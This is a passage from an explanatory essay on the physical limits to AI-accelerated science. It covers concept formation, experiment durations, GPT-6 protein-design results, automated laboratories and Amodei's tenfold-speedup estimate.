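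A few years earlier, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had trained a different kind of network on 30 years of real positions of the Sun, planets and moons. When they searched for a simple formula that matched what it had learned, they recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built Newton's laws of motion, and with them the concept of force, into the network, so it only had to learn how the force of gravity varies with mass and distance. The two studies suggest that a network can predict well without learning the right concept, and that building in a little structure helps a great deal in learning it.

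Games provide better evidence for machine-made concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero's chess that did not appear in human games. They taught these to four grandmasters, who became better at solving positions of the same kind. AlphaZero had discovered the patterns by acting and seeing the results, as Genewein and colleagues recommend, but in a small world whose rules a computer can apply perfectly.

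The example of a model trained only on pre-Newtonian knowledge is less decisive than it looks. Such a model probably couldn't reach general relativity, but nobody alive before Newton could have done so either. Einstein had two more centuries of mathematics and measurements to work with. One measurement, published in 1859, showed that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody could have learned that by thinking about older texts, because it required observing Mercury through a telescope. A fairer test would give a model everything physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did four years later.

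The Riemann hypothesis also dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years before a proof came with the help of AI in November 2026. This is strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat familiar arguments. Like the year's other proofs, it is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, since a proof can succeed by combining known concepts in a new way. Mathematicians could check whether the AI-assisted proofs of 2026 introduce definitions that are useful for other problems, which would be a sign of new concepts.

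Even that would be little evidence about whether AI can form concepts drawn from the senses. A mathematician can invent an object and prove things about it without measuring anything, and a proof checker can confirm the result within a computer. A biologist who suspects that a tissue contains an unknown type of cell, by contrast, has to find the cell. The mathematics of 2026 makes it less likely that a lack of reasoning ability would stop AI from forming such concepts, but it leaves open whether AI can recognise them in messy data.

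### Why experiments take as long as they do

Any new concept also has to agree with the world. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". An AI system may propose a new physical law in seconds, but confirming it takes as long as the experiment does. They name three obstacles to going faster: chemical reactions have their own rates, heavy things take time to move, and some systems, such as the weather or a new organism, are too complicated to simulate accurately for long.

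Molecules react only when they meet with enough energy. The rate of a reaction is

k = A e^(−E/RT)

where E is the energy the molecules need, T is the temperature in kelvins, R is a constant and A depends mainly on how often they meet. For a typical E of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming the mixture from 25 to 35 degrees Celsius nearly doubles the rate. Chemists can therefore hurry many reactions with heat, or with a catalyst that lowers E. A biologist who works with human cells has to keep them near 37 degrees, because they die if they get much hotter.

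Cells also have to copy their contents before they divide. The bacterium *E. coli* can do this in about 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish take about a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 rounds of division, which is less than seven hours for the bacterium and nearly three weeks for the human cells. An experimenter can grow cells in a thousand dishes at once, but each dish will still take just as long.

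Clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative. Suppose that 10% of patients have a heart attack within a year, and a drug reduces this to 8%. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the drug reduced the risk to 1%, about 100 in each group would be enough. A more effective drug therefore allows a smaller trial, but both trials would still have to follow their patients for a year.

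Factories combine physical delays with human ones. Builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its design strength. Once a chip factory is running, a silicon wafer takes roughly three months to go through more than a thousand steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. AI could help design a chip in an afternoon, but it would still take about three months to make the chip and find out whether it works. Permits, deliveries and disputes account for many of the years it takes to build a factory, but those delays are not physically necessary.

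Design can take up very little of the time needed to bring a vaccine into use. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of getting the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. An AI system that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days out of eleven months.

### Designing proteins and testing them

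In November 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could design proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into a shape. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five human targets. A specialised model then supplied the amino acids, and two others filtered out unpromising candidates. The laboratory company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

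The results varied a lot between targets, with 18 of the 35 successes for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. The model did better on easier tasks. When it had to write a new amino-acid sequence for a known structure, 85% of its designs worked for one target and 62% for another. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that the overall success rate of 10.9% is below the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is loose unless both models had equally difficult targets, but it is still remarkable for a general-purpose model to reach more than half the success rate of a specialised one.

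The failures matter more for the question of pace. Nearly nine in ten designs did not bind, although all had passed the computer filters. If a program could have identified the 35 that did bind, nobody would have needed to make the other 287. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Faisal notes that the paper gives no data on how strongly the proteins bind, what they do afterwards or whether they are toxic. Answering each of those questions will require more experiments, and eventually tests in patients.

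Testing designs in parallel makes the low success rate much less of a problem. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests one at a time needs about nine attempts on average to find one that binds. A laboratory that tests 20 at once has a 90% chance of finding at least one in the first round. With a better model, the laboratory would need to test fewer designs, but a round of testing would take just as long.

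### How much faster could research go?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, considered this question in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and research may likewise reach a point where more intelligence adds little because something else is in short supply. He lists five such things:

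- the speed of the outside world
- data, such as the measurements physicists could get only from a bigger particle accelerator
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Unpredictability is the easiest of these limits to quantify. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the system a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days, however intelligent the forecaster is.

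Amodei nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries, mostly of new tools, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that cleverer scientists would have made many of them sooner. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

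His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which derives from an immune system in bacteria. He writes that scientists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. The history only partly supports him. Researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007. Someone more intelligent might have thought of that experiment years earlier, but would still have had to do it, as well as the experiments needed to learn how the system cuts DNA.

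An invented project shows what a tenfold speedup would require. Suppose that a team needs 20 rounds of experiments, each of which takes two weeks to run and two weeks to interpret and plan:

| Who plans the research | Rounds | Weeks of experiments | Weeks of thinking | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| An AI system that thinks instantly | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The same system, if better choices halve the rounds | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
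| The same system, if wider parallel testing halves them again | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Instant thinking alone only doubles the project's speed, as Amdahl's law predicts. Needing fewer rounds brings the total speedup to eightfold. Amodei's tenfold guess is therefore plausible for laboratory work with short experiments, provided that AI is much better than people at choosing them, but much less plausible for a treatment whose effect takes ten years to appear. For ageing research, Amodei proposes looking for biomarkers, early signs in the body that reliably predict later health. These would shorten the wait a great deal, but researchers would first have to follow people long enough to show that the signs are reliable.

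AI systems have begun to run experiments in this way. In work that OpenAI published in February 2026, GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in a search for a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. R&D World reports that the system tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and produced nearly 150,000 measurements, while people prepared the chemicals, loaded the plates and supervised. Testing one mixture a day would have taken almost a century. The best recipe cut production costs by 40%.

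The task suited the method unusually well. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-science research, told Scientific American that it is hard to identify the best experiment and just as hard to check an answer. The team therefore chose a protein that glows green, so that a machine could quickly measure how much each mixture had made. Few questions in medicine have such a convenient signal, and researchers can't test treatments on patients as easily as they can test 384 mixtures on a plate.

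Running many tests in parallel also can't replace choosing the right ones. OpenAI estimates that two proteins used to turn adult cells back into stem cells have on the order of 10^1000 possible variants. Even a laboratory that tested 36,000 of them every second would cover a negligible share before the Sun burned out, so progress depends almost entirely on knowing which ones to try. A model trained on millions of natural proteins can help with that. More intelligence therefore reduces the number of experiments needed, although it can't make each one faster.

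Simulation could replace some experiments altogether, as it already does for the flow of air over a wing. A cell is much harder to simulate because researchers don't know all of its reactions or how fast they go. They have to measure these in slow experiments before they can build a simulation that replaces other experiments.

### Which of these limits bind

Animals and robots both gain experience of the physical world in real time. A robot can't practise pouring water faster than water falls. But many robots can contribute experience to one learner. If ten thousand robots practise for a day, a developer can train a single set of weights on 27 years of experience and copy it to all of them. Ten thousand apprentices can't pool their experience like that. The robots have this advantage because their models can be copied, as other AI models can, and not because of their bodies.

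The limit applies where the work is physical. More and better robot data would make today's robots more useful, and companies can get it by paying for robots and operators and taking the time to collect it. A body would add little for mathematics and most programming. It is unsettled whether lacking a body keeps AI from forming new scientific concepts.

The pace of experiments is unusual among the limits on AI because it is the same for everyone. Cells divide no faster for an AI system than for a graduate student. But waiting affects the two differently. Physicists at the University of Queensland have been watching pitch drip through a funnel since the late 1920s, at roughly one drop a decade, and John Mainstone looked after the experiment for 52 years without seeing a drop fall. An AI system's owner could pause it between drops. This advantage is small compared with an institution, though,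 because a university can also outlast its physicists.

Physical testing already limits the pace of drug development. A model can propose new proteins faster than a laboratory can make them, and the 35 that bound to a target would still have to be tested in cells, animals and patients. More money allows more tests to run at once, and better models will mean fewer wasted tests. Regulators can shorten the paperwork between trials, but they can't shorten the year it takes to see which patients in a trial have heart attacks.
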